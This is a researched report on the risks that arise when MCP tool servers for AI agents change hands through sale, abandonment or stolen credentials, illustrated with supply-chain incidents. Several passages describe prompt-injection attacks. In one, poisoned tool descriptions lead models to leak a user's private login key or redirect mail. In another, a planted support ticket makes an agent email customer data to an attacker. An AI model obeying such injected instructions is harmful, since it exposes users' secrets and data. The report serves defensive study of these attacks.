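# When trusted agent tool servers change hands: sale, abandonment and takeover

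## What a user approves when connecting a tool server

An AI agent is an application in which a language model carries out tasks for a user, such as answering mail or correcting a program. The model only produces text, so the agent depends on tools, which are functions that other software runs when the model requests them. A tool server is a program or web service that provides these tools. Most agents connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In July 2026 the project behind MCP counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits, the libraries programmers use to build MCP software (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

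The client is the application, such as a code editor or desktop assistant, that runs the agent and connects it to tool servers. When it connects to a server, it fetches a list of the server's tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it takes. It sends this list to the model with the user's request. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the client passes the call to the server and returns the result to the model. Because the model reads the descriptions before it picks a tool, their wording can steer what it does. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, found that all four popular clients they examined (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) trusted whatever descriptions a server supplied.

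Users usually find servers through a registry. Some registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, distribute packages, which are the released versions of a program. Others only list servers and link to them. The official MCP registry only lists servers, and the Model Context Protocol group that runs it calls it "a metadata catalog, not a package registry". According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, each entry contains the server's unique name, its location (a package name or web address) and instructions for starting it. The first part of the name, such as io.github.alice, is a namespace that the registry reserves for one publisher, who proves a right to it through a GitHub account or a domain. The code is nearly always stored elsewhere. Of the 52,539 servers that Li and Gao collected from four link-only registries in mid-2025, more than 99 percent were in public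 repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site.

### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the user's own machine, and the client starts it from a few lines of configuration. Suppose a developer called Alice publishes a mail server (the example is invented). The entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "mail": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@alice/mail-server@latest"]
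    }
  }
}
```

The word "mail" is only a label, which the Model Context Protocol guide to local servers calls "a friendly name". The command, npx, downloads a package from npm and runs it. The argument "-y" confirms the installation in advance, and the last argument specifies the package. As Li and Gao point out, the tag "latest" makes npx retrieve the newest version each time the command runs. The program can therefore change from one run to the next even if nobody edits the configuration. It runs with the permissions of the user's account, so unless the client confines it, it can read or delete any file that the user can.

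A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the client needs only an address, the server's endpoint:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "mail": {
      "type": "http",
      "url": "https://mcp.alicemail.example/mcp"
    }
  }
}
```

A user who connects to a remote server installs nothing and has no copy of the program to inspect. The operator can replace the software behind the address at any time, and the client can detect a change only through the tool list and the answers to calls. Many remote servers also require the user to sign in through a browser or supply a key.

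### What the client records

An approval is a user's or administrator's decision to let an agent use a tool server. The Model Context Protocol specification leaves consent and authorization to the client application, and clients handle them differently. Visual Studio Code's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code* describes a dialog that appears when a server first starts and again after its configuration changes, with a link to review the configuration. The dialog does not appear if the user starts the server directly from the configuration file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prompts the user before using servers from a project's shared configuration file, but Anthropic notes that it loads them without prompting in unattended runs, where no prompt can appear.

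How long the approval lasts depends on what the client then stores. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, showed that the code editor Cursor tied approval to the label alone. Someone with write access to a shared project could enter a harmless command under a label, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then swap in a command that gave the attacker access to the colleague's machine. Cursor ran the new command without a prompt every time the project was opened. Since version 1.3, released in July 2025, Cursor prompts again after any change to the entry, even an added space. This fixes the flaw the researchers found, but it doesn't detect a change of owner, because the text "@alice/mail-server@latest" stays the same when Alice sells the package.

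Companies that manage approvals centrally rely on the same few facts. An administrator of Claude Code can list permitted servers by web address, exact command or name, though Anthropic warns that the name "is not a security control" because users choose it. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes the same three kinds of entry for its Copilot clients and gives the same warning about names. The coding agent Cline matches local servers by their configured name. None of these lists has an entry for the publisher, the person or organisation in whose name a server is released. Even strict matching of commands doesn't establish which program will run. Claude Code compares a command argument by argument, in order, and rejects one with an extra flag, but the command is an instruction to fetch a program, and the program it fetches may be new.

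Many users consider who is behind a server. Visual Studio Code advises them to review the publisher before starting one, and Anthropic reviews servers against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, though it does not audit their security. Such judgments apply only to the server as it was when they were made. A user may have approved the mail server because Alice has a good reputation, but only a label, a command or an address remains afterwards.

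Clients also require permission for individual tool calls. By default they ask before each one, but the user can grant standing permission to avoid repeated prompts. In Visual Studio, the user selects "Allow" and a scope for the permission. Claude Code's permission rules identify a tool by its name and its server's name, so a rule that lets the agent send mail through a server named "mail" still applies if a new operator keeps both names. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, finds that the protocol has no built-in way for a client to check that a server's tool descriptions, code or behaviour are unchanged since approval.

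### The parts of control

Control here means the practical power to decide what an approved server does next. For most servers, this power is split among several accounts and rights that different people acquired at different times, rather than being a single thing Alice has and could hand over. Suppose the mail server exists as both an npm package and a web service, and that it grew with help from whoever was available, as small projects often do.

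| Part of control | Who holds it in the example | What the holder can do | How it can be lost separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source repository | Alice, through her GitHub account | Change the code that goes into later releases | An access token leaks and gives a stranger write access |
| Package registry account | Ben, who published the first version | Release anything under the approved package name | Ben loses interest and gives the account to a volunteer |
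| Build system | Carla, who wrote the release script | Alter the package between source and release | Someone steals the publishing credential that the script uses |
| Domain | Alice's former employer, which paid for it | Point the approved address at another machine | The employer stops renewing it |
| Hosting account | Dan, a contractor | Replace the program behind the address | Dan's firm is sold |
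| Maintainer's e-mail | Alice, at her old university's address | Reset the passwords of accounts that rely on it | The university closes the address and later reissues it |
| Registry listing | Alice, through the namespace io.github.alice | Send new users to a different package or address | Alice renames her GitHub account and a stranger claims the old name |

These parts affect different users. A hostile release from Ben's npm account runs on local users' machines at their next launch, but it affects remote users only if Dan installs it on the service. Someone who takes over the domain can affect remote users but not local ones. A false registry listing misleads new users, while people who connected earlier keep the command or address already in their configuration. Write access to the repository harms nobody until somebody makes a release, but where Carla's script publishes every change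 automatically, it gives the same power as the npm account. Control of the e-mail address doesn't affect users directly, but whoever has it can get into several of the other accounts.

Li and Gao note that two of the registries they studied, mcp.so and MCP Store, host servers as well as listing them, and give users an address on the registry's own domain. A user who connects that way depends on the registry's operator for the domain and the hosting, however careful Alice is with her own accounts. A large company may control every part of its server except the infrastructure behind the registry listing, and those parts may pass to the new owner together when the company changes hands.

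### Changed control and changed code

A change of control happens when this power passes to another party, whether by consent, theft or neglect. It need not change the program. If Alice sells the mail server and the buyer leaves it alone for six months, users still run the software they approved, at the same address, and a comparison of files shows no difference. The risk has changed, though, because the next release will come from somebody the users never considered.

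A server's code can also change while the same person controls it. Alice might fix a bug, add a tool for searching attachments, or reword a description. Honest operators make such changes constantly, and the standard lets a server change its tools while connected and notify the client. Claude Code responds to that notice by fetching the new list mid-session. The four clients that Li and Gao examined also fetched new descriptions whenever they restarted, and checked none of them. If a client treated every such change as a possible takeover, it would raise alarms about Alice's ordinary work, and users would learn to click through them.

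A hostile takeover normally involves both a new owner and new code, but these changes may happen months apart, and each leaves its own evidence. Pinning, which fixes an approval to an exact version, file fingerprint or address, can expose changed code in a local package, but it doesn't show that the package has a new owner. A domain ownership record can show that, though not whether the code has changed. Changes to a remote server's code are harder to detect because the user cannot examine the code, and the server's address can stay the same however often the code is rewritten.

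One case falls between the two. *MCP-38* describes a server that loads its main code from an outside delivery network each time it runs. Someone who breaks into that network can change what the server does, even though the package is identical and Alice still holds every account in the table. Whether this is a change of control is partly a matter of definition, but it belongs with the others because in practice a stranger now decides what the approved server does. The table would therefore need another row for each outside service that supplies running code.

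### What a hostile successor inherits

What a new owner gains depends on which part of the server changed hands. Claude Code stores sign-in tokens for each endpoint and refreshes them automatically, so a new owner of the domain can receive the credentials that clients send to the old address. Someone who takes over the hosting account may find more valuable credentials. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live remote servers. Of these, 30 percent used OAuth, the common standard for browser sign-in, 29 percent used fixed tokens or keys, and 41 percent asked for no credentials. Most of the servers in the last group that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations. Of the 119 OAuth servers that they could test fully, 81 also held delegated access to an outside service, as a mail server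 does when it reads a user's mailbox. Many servers obtain such authorization once and then keep the resulting credentials (*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, 2026), so a new owner would not have to ask the user again. If the server runs on the user's own machine, the new owner gets the user's account permissions and any keys in the configuration. Standing permissions for tool calls also carry over, whether the server is remote or local.

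The successor also gains control of the server's tool descriptions, which the model reads. In the description of a simple addition tool, Li and Gao told the model to read the user's private login key and pass it along as a "sidenote". They tried this five times with each pairing of client and model. The attack worked every time in the seven pairings that used Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 20 to 80 percent of runs with GPT-4o. Those models are now old, and current ones may resist better. In a second experiment, the hostile description belonged to one server and the mail tool to another. The description gave the attacker's address as the real recipient of any message, and in most settings the model addressed the mail there without calling the hostile tool. A stranger who acquires a neglected calculator server may therefore be able to redirect mail that Alice's server sends for the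 user, even though Alice's server is still honestly run.

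## Sale, handover and abandonment

Control of a tool server can pass to a stranger without a break-in. The owner may sell the project, take on a partner, give it to a volunteer or stop maintaining it. A buyer, partner or volunteer receives genuine credentials, so a hostile release from any of them reaches users through the same channel as an honest one. Tool servers are new, and most of the evidence about these routes comes from other software that people approve once and that then updates automatically: npm packages, WordPress plugins, browser extensions, and scripts that web pages load from an outside address.

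### Sales of projects and companies

If Alice sells her mail server, the buyer needs control of everything from the source repository to the hosting account. She can hand over her passwords, which leaves every account name unchanged. Or she can give the buyer's accounts the same rights as hers and then withdraw her own, which leaves a new name in the registry's records. If she has a company and sells that, no account needs to move. WP Tavern's *Plugin Directory Limits Ownership and Committer Changes* discusses whether WordPress, the website software, should notify users when a plugin gets a new owner, and notes that the purchase of a company would not necessarily show up in the plugin directory.

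The directory's transfer procedure is described in its guide, *Transferring Your Plugin to a New Owner*. The owner of a plugin with fewer than 10,000 users gives the new owner permission to release code, then selects that person from a menu. The owner of a larger plugin must e-mail the directory's team from the owner's address and give a reason for the transfer. The team may refuse or delay the request if the plugin is critical to WordPress or if the e-mail may not be genuine. These checks guard against a thief who poses as the owner, but they do little against a malicious buyer, because the owner has consented to the sale.

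One such sale took place in early 2025. An Indian team had built more than 30 free plugins under the name Essential Plugin. When revenue fell by 35 to 45 percent, one of the founders listed the business on Flippa, a marketplace for online businesses, and a buyer known only as "Kris" paid a six-figure sum for it. anchor.host's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* reconstructs what followed from stored copies of one plugin. The buyer opened a new directory account, "essentialplugin", on 12 May 2025, and the last changes from the old team's account, "wponlinesupport", came within four days. Anyone who noticed the switch could have assumed that the same company had started using its brand name.

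The new account's first change, on 8 August, added a backdoor that let a remote server choose a function and run it on the customer's website. The release notes mentioned only a compatibility check. The backdoor was in an analytics module that had worked harmlessly for years, and it stayed inactive for eight months. On 5 and 6 April 2026 the attacker activated it, and it began inserting spam that only Google's crawler could see. WordPress.org closed all 31 plugins on 7 April and forced an update the next day. The update disabled the backdoor but did not remove the spam code already in websites' configuration files. InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026) puts the plugins' combined installations at 400,000. The security company Wordfence (2026) gives the sale as the cause in its vulnerability record. The plugins' users had received no notice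 of the sale.

The method dates back to at least 2017, when a buyer paid $15,000 for Display Widgets, a plugin with 200,000 installations, and used it to insert advertising for payday loans. According to Wordfence's *Display Widgets Plugin Includes Malicious Code to Publish Spam on WP Sites*, the sale took place on 21 June, and the next day a consultant reported that the plugin was installing code from an outside server. WordPress.org removed and readmitted the plugin three times before removing it a fourth time. New owners can also upset users without adding anything malicious. WP Tavern recalls that the buyers of WP User Avatar, which had 400,000 users, turned it overnight from a tool for profile pictures into a full membership system.

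WordPress.org has since begun checking every plugin release. *Automated security review for plugin releases* describes a six-hour delay, in place since 5 June 2026, during which several AI models and a scanner examine the changes. On 28 July this review flagged a backdoor in a plugin with about 20,000 installations, and the team closed the plugin before any site received the release through the update system. WordPress.org now blocks high-risk releases automatically. The review examines code, not ownership, so sales still go unannounced, and a buyer can pass the review as long as the plugin's updates look harmless.

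Browser extensions change hands in a similar way, and the new owner keeps the permissions that users gave the old one. Owners sell them on auction sites and complete the transfer with an online form, according to Make Tech Easier, and users can see the change only in the developer details. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the developer of QuickLens, an extension for searching with images from the screen, offered it for sale two days after publishing it in October 2025. The listed owner changed on 1 February 2026. On 17 February about 7,000 users received an update that removed protections against foreign scripts and tried to steal cryptocurrency (date and number from SC Media). The update also requested new permissions, which an attentive user could have noticed. Google had given "featured" badges to both QuickLens and ShotBird, a screenshot tool by the same developer. ShotBird became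 malicious after what *From a Sophisticated Browser-Extension Supply-Chain Compromise to a VibeCoded Twist* (monxresearch-sec, 2026) calls an apparent transfer. LayerX, a security company, found that the listed owner of several other extensions had also changed shortly before the first malicious update.

Polyfill.io is a closer precedent for remote tool servers. The service supplied small scripts that helped old browsers display modern web pages. A website's owner added one line with the service's address to a page, and each visitor's browser then fetched the code directly. Andrew Betts built the service at the Financial Times in 2014. The newspaper handed the project to its long-time maintainer, Jake Champion, in about 2023, and in February 2024 the domain and the GitHub repository went to Funnull, a Chinese-operated company, according to a timeline by the security company cside. Betts had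 no say in the transfer. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), he wrote that he had never owned the domain and urged websites to remove the service immediately.

Few did, and four months later the security company Sansec disclosed that the domain was sending malware to visitors' phones. TechTarget reported that more than 100,000 websites used it. The line that loaded the script in their pages had not changed, so owners who had not read the warning saw nothing wrong. A web page can specify the fingerprint of a script it expects, but polyfill.io tailored its code to each browser, so no single fingerprint would have matched every version. Fingerprints have the same limitation with a remote tool server, because its answers depend on the question.

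### Appointing a co-maintainer

A co-maintainer joins the owner instead of replacing them, and usually receives rights one at a time as trust grows. An attacker used this process over more than two years to gain control of xz, a compression library present in many Linux systems. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran it as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, harmless patches. The following spring, two other people complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to step aside. He replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) concludes that the complainers were probably invented to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control.

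The rights then passed to Jia Tan in stages. In November 2022 Collin replaced his own address for bug reports with one that reached both him and Jia Tan. By 30 December Jia Tan could change the repository directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan built and published a release. In January 2024 Jia Tan gained control of the project's website by moving it to GitHub's hosting service. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) says that Jia Tan created the project's organisation on GitHub and therefore owned it, although the *Timeline* says Jia Tan joined an existing one. Users saw a new name on announcements and in the list of contacts. Collin still held the project's domain, and after the attack he used it to take the website back.

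Jia Tan hid the backdoor in files that looked like ordinary test data. The right to make releases mattered most, because the script that activated the backdoor was in the archive published as version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024 but not in the repository, where other programmers might have read it. On the Linux systems it targeted, the backdoor let whoever held a secret key run commands through the remote-login program. Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, found it a month later because logins were using too much processor time. By then it had reached only test versions of the major Linux distributions.

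Przymus and Durieux examined 1,020 commits, which are recorded changes to the code, along with the project's messages and GitHub activity. Eight of the commits were malicious. Jia Tan contributed mostly documentation and translations, which drew little scrutiny but built a record of steady work. In hindsight, the attacker's rapid changes in expertise and hours worked look suspicious, but Collin could also have seen them as signs of a keen and able volunteer. A maintainer who treats such people as suspects will drive away the help the project needs.

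### Adopting an orphaned project

An orphaned project has an owner on record who no longer works on it. Often a volunteer offers to take over, and the owner, relieved to stop handling requests, gives the volunteer the right to publish under the same name to the same users.

Event-stream, an npm package for handling data streams, had gone about two years without a substantive update when a user called right9ctrl offered to help. According to the security company Snyk, the original maintainer, Dominic Tarr, gave this stranger publishing rights. The package averaged about two million downloads a week at the time, according to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* by Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues. On 9 September 2018 the new maintainer released version 3.3.6, which required another package, flatmap-stream, that npm installed along with it. The hostile code was in flatmap-stream,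 so anyone who read only event-stream's own files would have seen just one more dependency.

The code also targeted only one program, a Bitcoin wallet called Copay. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, it read the description of whatever program was using it and tried that text as a decryption key, and only Copay's description worked. When Copay's developers built a release, the decrypted code inserted itself into the app, where it looked for accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin and sent their private keys to the attacker. It did nothing in other programs, which helps explain why it lasted until npm's security team heard of it on 26 November. By then users had downloaded the malicious code about 8 million times, according to Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018).

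The new parties differed widely in how long they waited before doing harm:

| Project | New party had control | First hostile release | Discovery or first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display Widgets | 21 June 2017 | By 22 June 2017 | 22 June 2017 |
| event-stream | By 9 September 2018 | 9 September 2018 | November 2018 |
| xz | By 30 December 2022 | 24 February 2024 | 28 March 2024 |
| polyfill.io | February 2024 | February 2024 | June 2024 |
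| Essential Plugin | May 2025 | 8 August 2025 | April 2026 |
| QuickLens | 1 February 2026 | 17 February 2026 | By March 2026 |

The wait ranged from a day to fourteen months, so a few weeks without trouble after a sale are poor evidence that the buyer is honest. In the Essential Plugin case, even the hostile release showed no outward sign of being hostile for eight months.

### Tool servers that have changed hands

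As of December 2026, no tool server is publicly known to have turned hostile after a sale or handover. Warnings sometimes mention a note-taking server whose buyer began to upload users' conversations. That story appears in opcldatabase's *MCP Server Supply Chain* (2026), which labels its examples as illustrative composites. The first hostile server found in real use was a mail server called postmark-mcp. The mail company Postmark told The Hacker News (2025) that the server was an impersonation, so it was not a product that Postmark had sold or handed over.

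The lack of cases is only weak reassurance, because a hostile handover would be hard to recognise from outside. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers listed in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had more than one. Of these, 370 had moved their remote endpoint to a different host under the same registry name. Most of these moves were probably routine, such as a change of hosting company. But if Alice moved her server to a cheaper host, or her buyer moved it to a machine that copies the mail, the change would produce the same kind of record, and Kraishan found nothing in the registry that would distinguish the two.

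Some marketplaces have a built-in transfer function. Smithery, which lists and hosts tool servers, lets a program move a server from one namespace to another with a single request. According to Smithery's *Transfer a server*, the caller must have write access to both namespaces, so a stranger cannot take a server or move one into someone else's namespace. For a sale, the buyer or seller must first give the other write access, or a third party must have access to both namespaces. Smithery then returns the server's new full name, such as "my-team/weather". The documented procedure has no step for telling existing users or asking for their consent.

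A careful client could notice the new name. But WordPress plugins and npm packages keep their names when they change owners, and so would a Smithery server if the seller handed over the whole account that controls the namespace. A buyer who wants to avoid attention therefore has a reason to take over the account instead of using the transfer function.

### Neglect without a successor

An abandoned server that keeps running can harm users even if nobody takes it over. Pan's *The MCP Server Graveyard* describes how this happens with the many servers that only translate an agent's requests for another company's service. When that service adds a required field or changes its sign-in method, the abandoned server keeps sending requests in the old form. Its tool descriptions also go out of date, so the model fills in inputs that no longer work and may report success when the call has failed. Researchers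 also publish flaws in the libraries the server was built from, and nobody installs the fixes.

Anthropic's reference servers, which the company wrote to demonstrate MCP, are the best-documented example. On 29 May 2025 it archived more than a dozen of them, with a notice that they would get no more security updates (the directory Glama reproduces the notice). One of them connects an agent to Postgres, a widely used database, and is supposed to let the agent read data but not change it. The server runs each query in a read-only transaction, in which the database refuses any change. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found that the server accepted several commands in one query. If the first is COMMIT, which ends the transaction, the database runs the rest without the restriction, including a command to delete every table. An outsider might do this by asking a company's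 chatbot to run the query.

A researcher had reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's first release. Datadog reported it again on 1 April 2025 and supplied a patch. Anthropic fixed the source code on the day it archived the project, but the npm package remained vulnerable. In August 2025 that package still had 21,000 downloads a week. By the following spring it had 312,391 in a month, three times as many as in November, according to Pauly's *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs*. Pauly sells a competing product, and points out that the figure includes demonstrations and automated test runs. The number of people at risk is therefore much smaller than the number of downloads, but downloads have risen even though Anthropic has told people not to rely on the server.

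The server for SQLite, a smaller kind of database, had a related flaw. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes an attack on a company whose agent sorts customer complaints. The attacker submits a complaint containing database commands that create a second, open ticket with instructions for the model. The agent reads this ticket, follows the instructions and mails customer data to the attacker. Trend Micro reported the flaw in June 2025, after the server was archived, and Anthropic replied that an archived demonstration was out of scope. That position is defensible for code labelled as unfit for production, but by then other people had copied the repository more than 5,000 times, and each copy's owner must find and fix the flaw separately.

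*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) treats a lack of recent commits as a warning sign and describes a long tail of outdated servers as a security risk. Kraishan's figures only partly support this. Servers with archived repositories had about one and a half times the odds of a serious weakness in their code, after allowing for size, age and popularity, but whether the code had been updated in the past 180 days made no reliable difference. TrendAI also found, across 9,695 servers, that activity did not reliably indicate security. However, Kraishan's scanner looked for risky patterns in each server's own code, so it would miss newly published flaws in the libraries a server uses, where neglect probably does the most damage.

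The second harm is that neglect makes a package easier for someone else to take over. An absent owner may welcome an offer of help, as Tarr did, or may sell cheaply, and no one checks what the successor does. The archived Postgres package is harder to take over than its download numbers might suggest. ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* still listed three accounts with publishing rights after the package was deprecated, each also responsible for more than 40 other packages. A stranger would need one of those accounts, or the consent of someone who has one.

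Small community servers are more exposed. Chi, in *Every 10th MCP server is one person*, estimates that roughly 10 percent of the servers in the catalogue of Archestra, a company that sells protection against such risks, have only one developer. If that developer leaves, nobody is left to question a newcomer. Of the 17,190 servers in Kraishan's census that named a GitHub repository, 2,548, or about 15 percent, pointed to one that no longer existed or was no longer public. If the owner has deleted the whole account, a stranger may be able to claim its name without anyone's permission.

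### The case for letting projects change hands

Without transfers, most volunteer projects would last only as long as one person's interest in them. In its account of event-stream, Snyk calls the transfer of ownership fairly common in open source and a normal way to keep a project alive. Bad handovers are often remedied by another handover. npm took ownership of event-stream to stop further abuse. After the attack on xz, a long-standing contributor became its second main maintainer, and Przymus and Durieux found the project more active than before Jia Tan arrived.

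A successor can also use a new name. Anyone may copy an open-source project and continue it as a fork, a separate version with its own name and owner. Pan recommends that companies fork an abandoned server they depend on if the service behind it is stable. Zed Industries, which makes a code editor, already had a fork of the Postgres server. Zed applied Datadog's patch on 9 April 2025, the day it received it, seven weeks before Anthropic corrected the original. Because a fork has a new name, users must choose and approve it, so its owner does not automatically inherit their trust in the original.

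The drawback is that most users never make that choice. The repaired Postgres fork had been available for about a year when downloads of the flawed original passed 300,000 a month. The network companies Fastly and Cloudflare had put safe copies of polyfill.io online by the end of February 2024, but more than 100,000 websites were still using the sold domain in June. If Anthropic had transferred its npm package to Zed under the old name, everyone whose configuration fetched the latest version would have received the repair at the next launch. They would also have begun running code from a company they had never approved, with no more warning than Essential Plugin's customers had.

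## Stolen maintainer accounts and publishing credentials

A thief can take over a tool server without its owner's consent, even while the owner is still active. Access to each account behind the server depends on a credential, such as a password, a login session or an access token (a string of characters that lets a program act for an account). Anyone with a valid credential can publish as the owner. In 2026, thieves did this with several packages that agents and their developers use.

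### How a thief comes to publish as the owner

Phishing is the simplest method. The thief sends Alice a message that seems to come from npm or GitHub, with a link to a fake login page, where she types her password. If the real site also requires a one-time code, the fake page can ask for it, pass it on within seconds and keep the resulting session. A thief who controls her e-mail address, perhaps by registering its expired domain, can request a password reset.

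Access tokens leak because people have to store them where programs can read them. Li and Gao looked for them in the sample configurations on mcp.so, which show users how to start a server. They found a maintainer's token in nine of 5,659 configurations, and five of those tokens still worked in July 2025. The rate is low, about one in 630, but anyone could read those pages. The damage someone could do with a token depends on the rights the maintainer gave it, which might cover one repository or all of them.

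Malware on a developer's machine can steal many credentials at once, because it can read the files where programs keep tokens, login keys and browser sessions. Attackers also target the build system, which turns source code into a release and often holds a publishing token. A thief who can change the build system's instructions can extract the token or use the system to publish a malicious version. On 11 May 2026, attackers got in through the build system of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious package files within six minutes, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

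For a server like Alice's, a stolen hosting or domain login affects remote users at once. The credentials for the code differ more in their reach:

| Stolen credential | What the thief can change | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub login | Source code, downloadable release files and the registry listing under io.github.alice | New users, and existing ones once a release follows |
| GitHub access token | Only the repositories and actions it covers | Depends on those rights |
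| npm or PyPI publishing token | New versions of the package, with no change to the source repository | Local users, at their next launch or update |
| Secrets in the build system | Whatever the build publishes, which may be the package, the web service or both | Local users, remote users or both |

### The LiteLLM release of October 2026

Thieves often use one stolen credential to reach the next. LiteLLM is an open-source program that applications use to call more than 100 AI services, and it includes a gateway that gives agents access to tool servers. Companies often run it as a central service that stores their keys for all the AI providers they use. A thief who breaks into one such machine therefore gets all of those keys, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch user forum.

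*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes the company's own investigation, which traced the attack to a mistake on 27 May. Somebody committed a configuration file containing the master key for an internal agent-running system to a public repository. The company noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the internal system and found a GitHub token there. The system needed the token to propose code changes, for which narrow rights would have been enough, but this token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation.

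The attacker used the owner's rights to add workflows (scripts that GitHub runs automatically) that sent out any secrets the build system could read, including two engineers' tokens. The attacker then tried to make the release system fetch the package from a malicious repository instead. That change needed approval, which the attacker could not get, so they used the owner's token to turn off the restriction.

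Normally, an engineer started a LiteLLM release and a special account, locked to a device in the company's office, had to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to get bug fixes out faster, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and the other to approve it. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, but that this would have left a more conspicuous record.

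The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The company noticed shortly before 13:00 and had the PyPI release frozen at 13:23. Removing the container images, ready-to-run copies that many companies use on their servers, took until 14:20 because the staff with access had to be woken. The images tagged "latest" and "main-stable" were also malicious, so companies that had chosen the stable line for safety received the malware too.

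*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. The number of people affected is probably smaller, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. But the malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

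### Agent memory and MCP-themed packages

The attack on MemTensor a month earlier affected software more like a tool server. MemTensor develops MemOS, open-source software that lets agents store and recall information between tasks. One of its npm packages connects this memory to OpenClaw, a program for running agents. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) describes three malicious versions of that package and one of MemTensor's Python package, MemoryOS.

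林 (2026) reports in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* that the attacker entered through a maintainer's GitHub account and pushed changes that made MemTensor's release workflows leak the publishing tokens for npm and PyPI. The malicious versions appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC on 23 September. On npm they alternated with clean ones, with 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 malicious and 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 harmless. 林 suggests that the attacker was testing improvements. Two users who updated an hour apart could have received one malicious version and one clean one.

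Many attacks on npm run their code during installation, and some security tools check for that. This malware instead ran when OpenClaw's gateway started and each time the agent recalled a memory, which also gave it the text of the user's prompt. Recalling memories is the package's ordinary job, so users had no reason to find this activity odd. PyPI blocked the Python package the same day, but the malicious npm versions were still available when The Hacker News published its report. MemOS had about 11,500 stars on GitHub, which indicate interest but not how many people installed the malicious versions. The malware also contained functions for infecting other packages, though 林 had reported no sign by 26 September that it had spread.

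Shai-Hulud, a worm that has attacked npm since September 2025, steals credentials from a developer's machine, uses them to publish infected versions of that developer's packages, and repeats the process on the machines of people who install them. TeamPCP, the group behind it, released its source code in May 2026, and copies soon followed. On 4 August, according to Phoenix Security, an attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a storage library with about 127 million weekly downloads, and published a variant of the worm. Within half an hour, the same malware had appeared in the packages of nine unrelated organisations. Most users install keyv only as a dependency of other software, so a tool server can carry such malware even if nobody has stolen its own maintainer's credentials.

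A June variant called Hades reached packages with MCP in their names. The Hacker News (2026) reported a first wave of 19 Python packages, in which a startup file launched the malware whenever Python ran. The malware collected, among other things, MCP configurations, which often contain keys to the services behind tool servers. Victims of theft are usually told to cancel their tokens, but Hades installed a background program that deleted the user's files if someone cancelled a stolen GitHub token.

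A second wave on 8 June affected at least 29 packages, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 100 NPM, PyPI Packages Hit in New Shai-Hulud Supply Chain Attacks*. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1072* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that attackers used stolen credentials that day to publish malicious releases of openai-mcp. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1075* (2026) and *PYSEC-2026-1069* (2026) record the same for tiktoken-mcp and instructor-mcp, respectively.

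It is less clear that anyone had approved these servers. SC Media describes the MCP-themed packages as new packages that the attackers created under names resembling well-known software. For another of them, langchain-core-mcp, OSV's *MAL-2026-5318* (2026) contains conflicting reports from two contributors. One calls the package an impersonation of the LangChain project, while the other lists its versions as compromised. Both could be true if the attackers used a stolen PyPI account to upload a new package. In that case, the theft gave them an established account from which to deceive new users, but the package had no existing users. The June wave is therefore weaker evidence than the MemTensor attack that thieves take over agent tools already in use.

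### Months between theft and use

Someone who steals an account may wait before using it. On 19 October 2026, an attacker replaced the download files of a command-line program from the French cloud company OVHcloud with malware that searched for secrets. Markovic (2026), in *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub*, gives the time of the attack as 14:47 to 16:21, or 94 minutes. The attacker used a developer's GitHub account to alter five existing releases directly, but did not touch the source code or the build system, so users who built the program themselves were safe.

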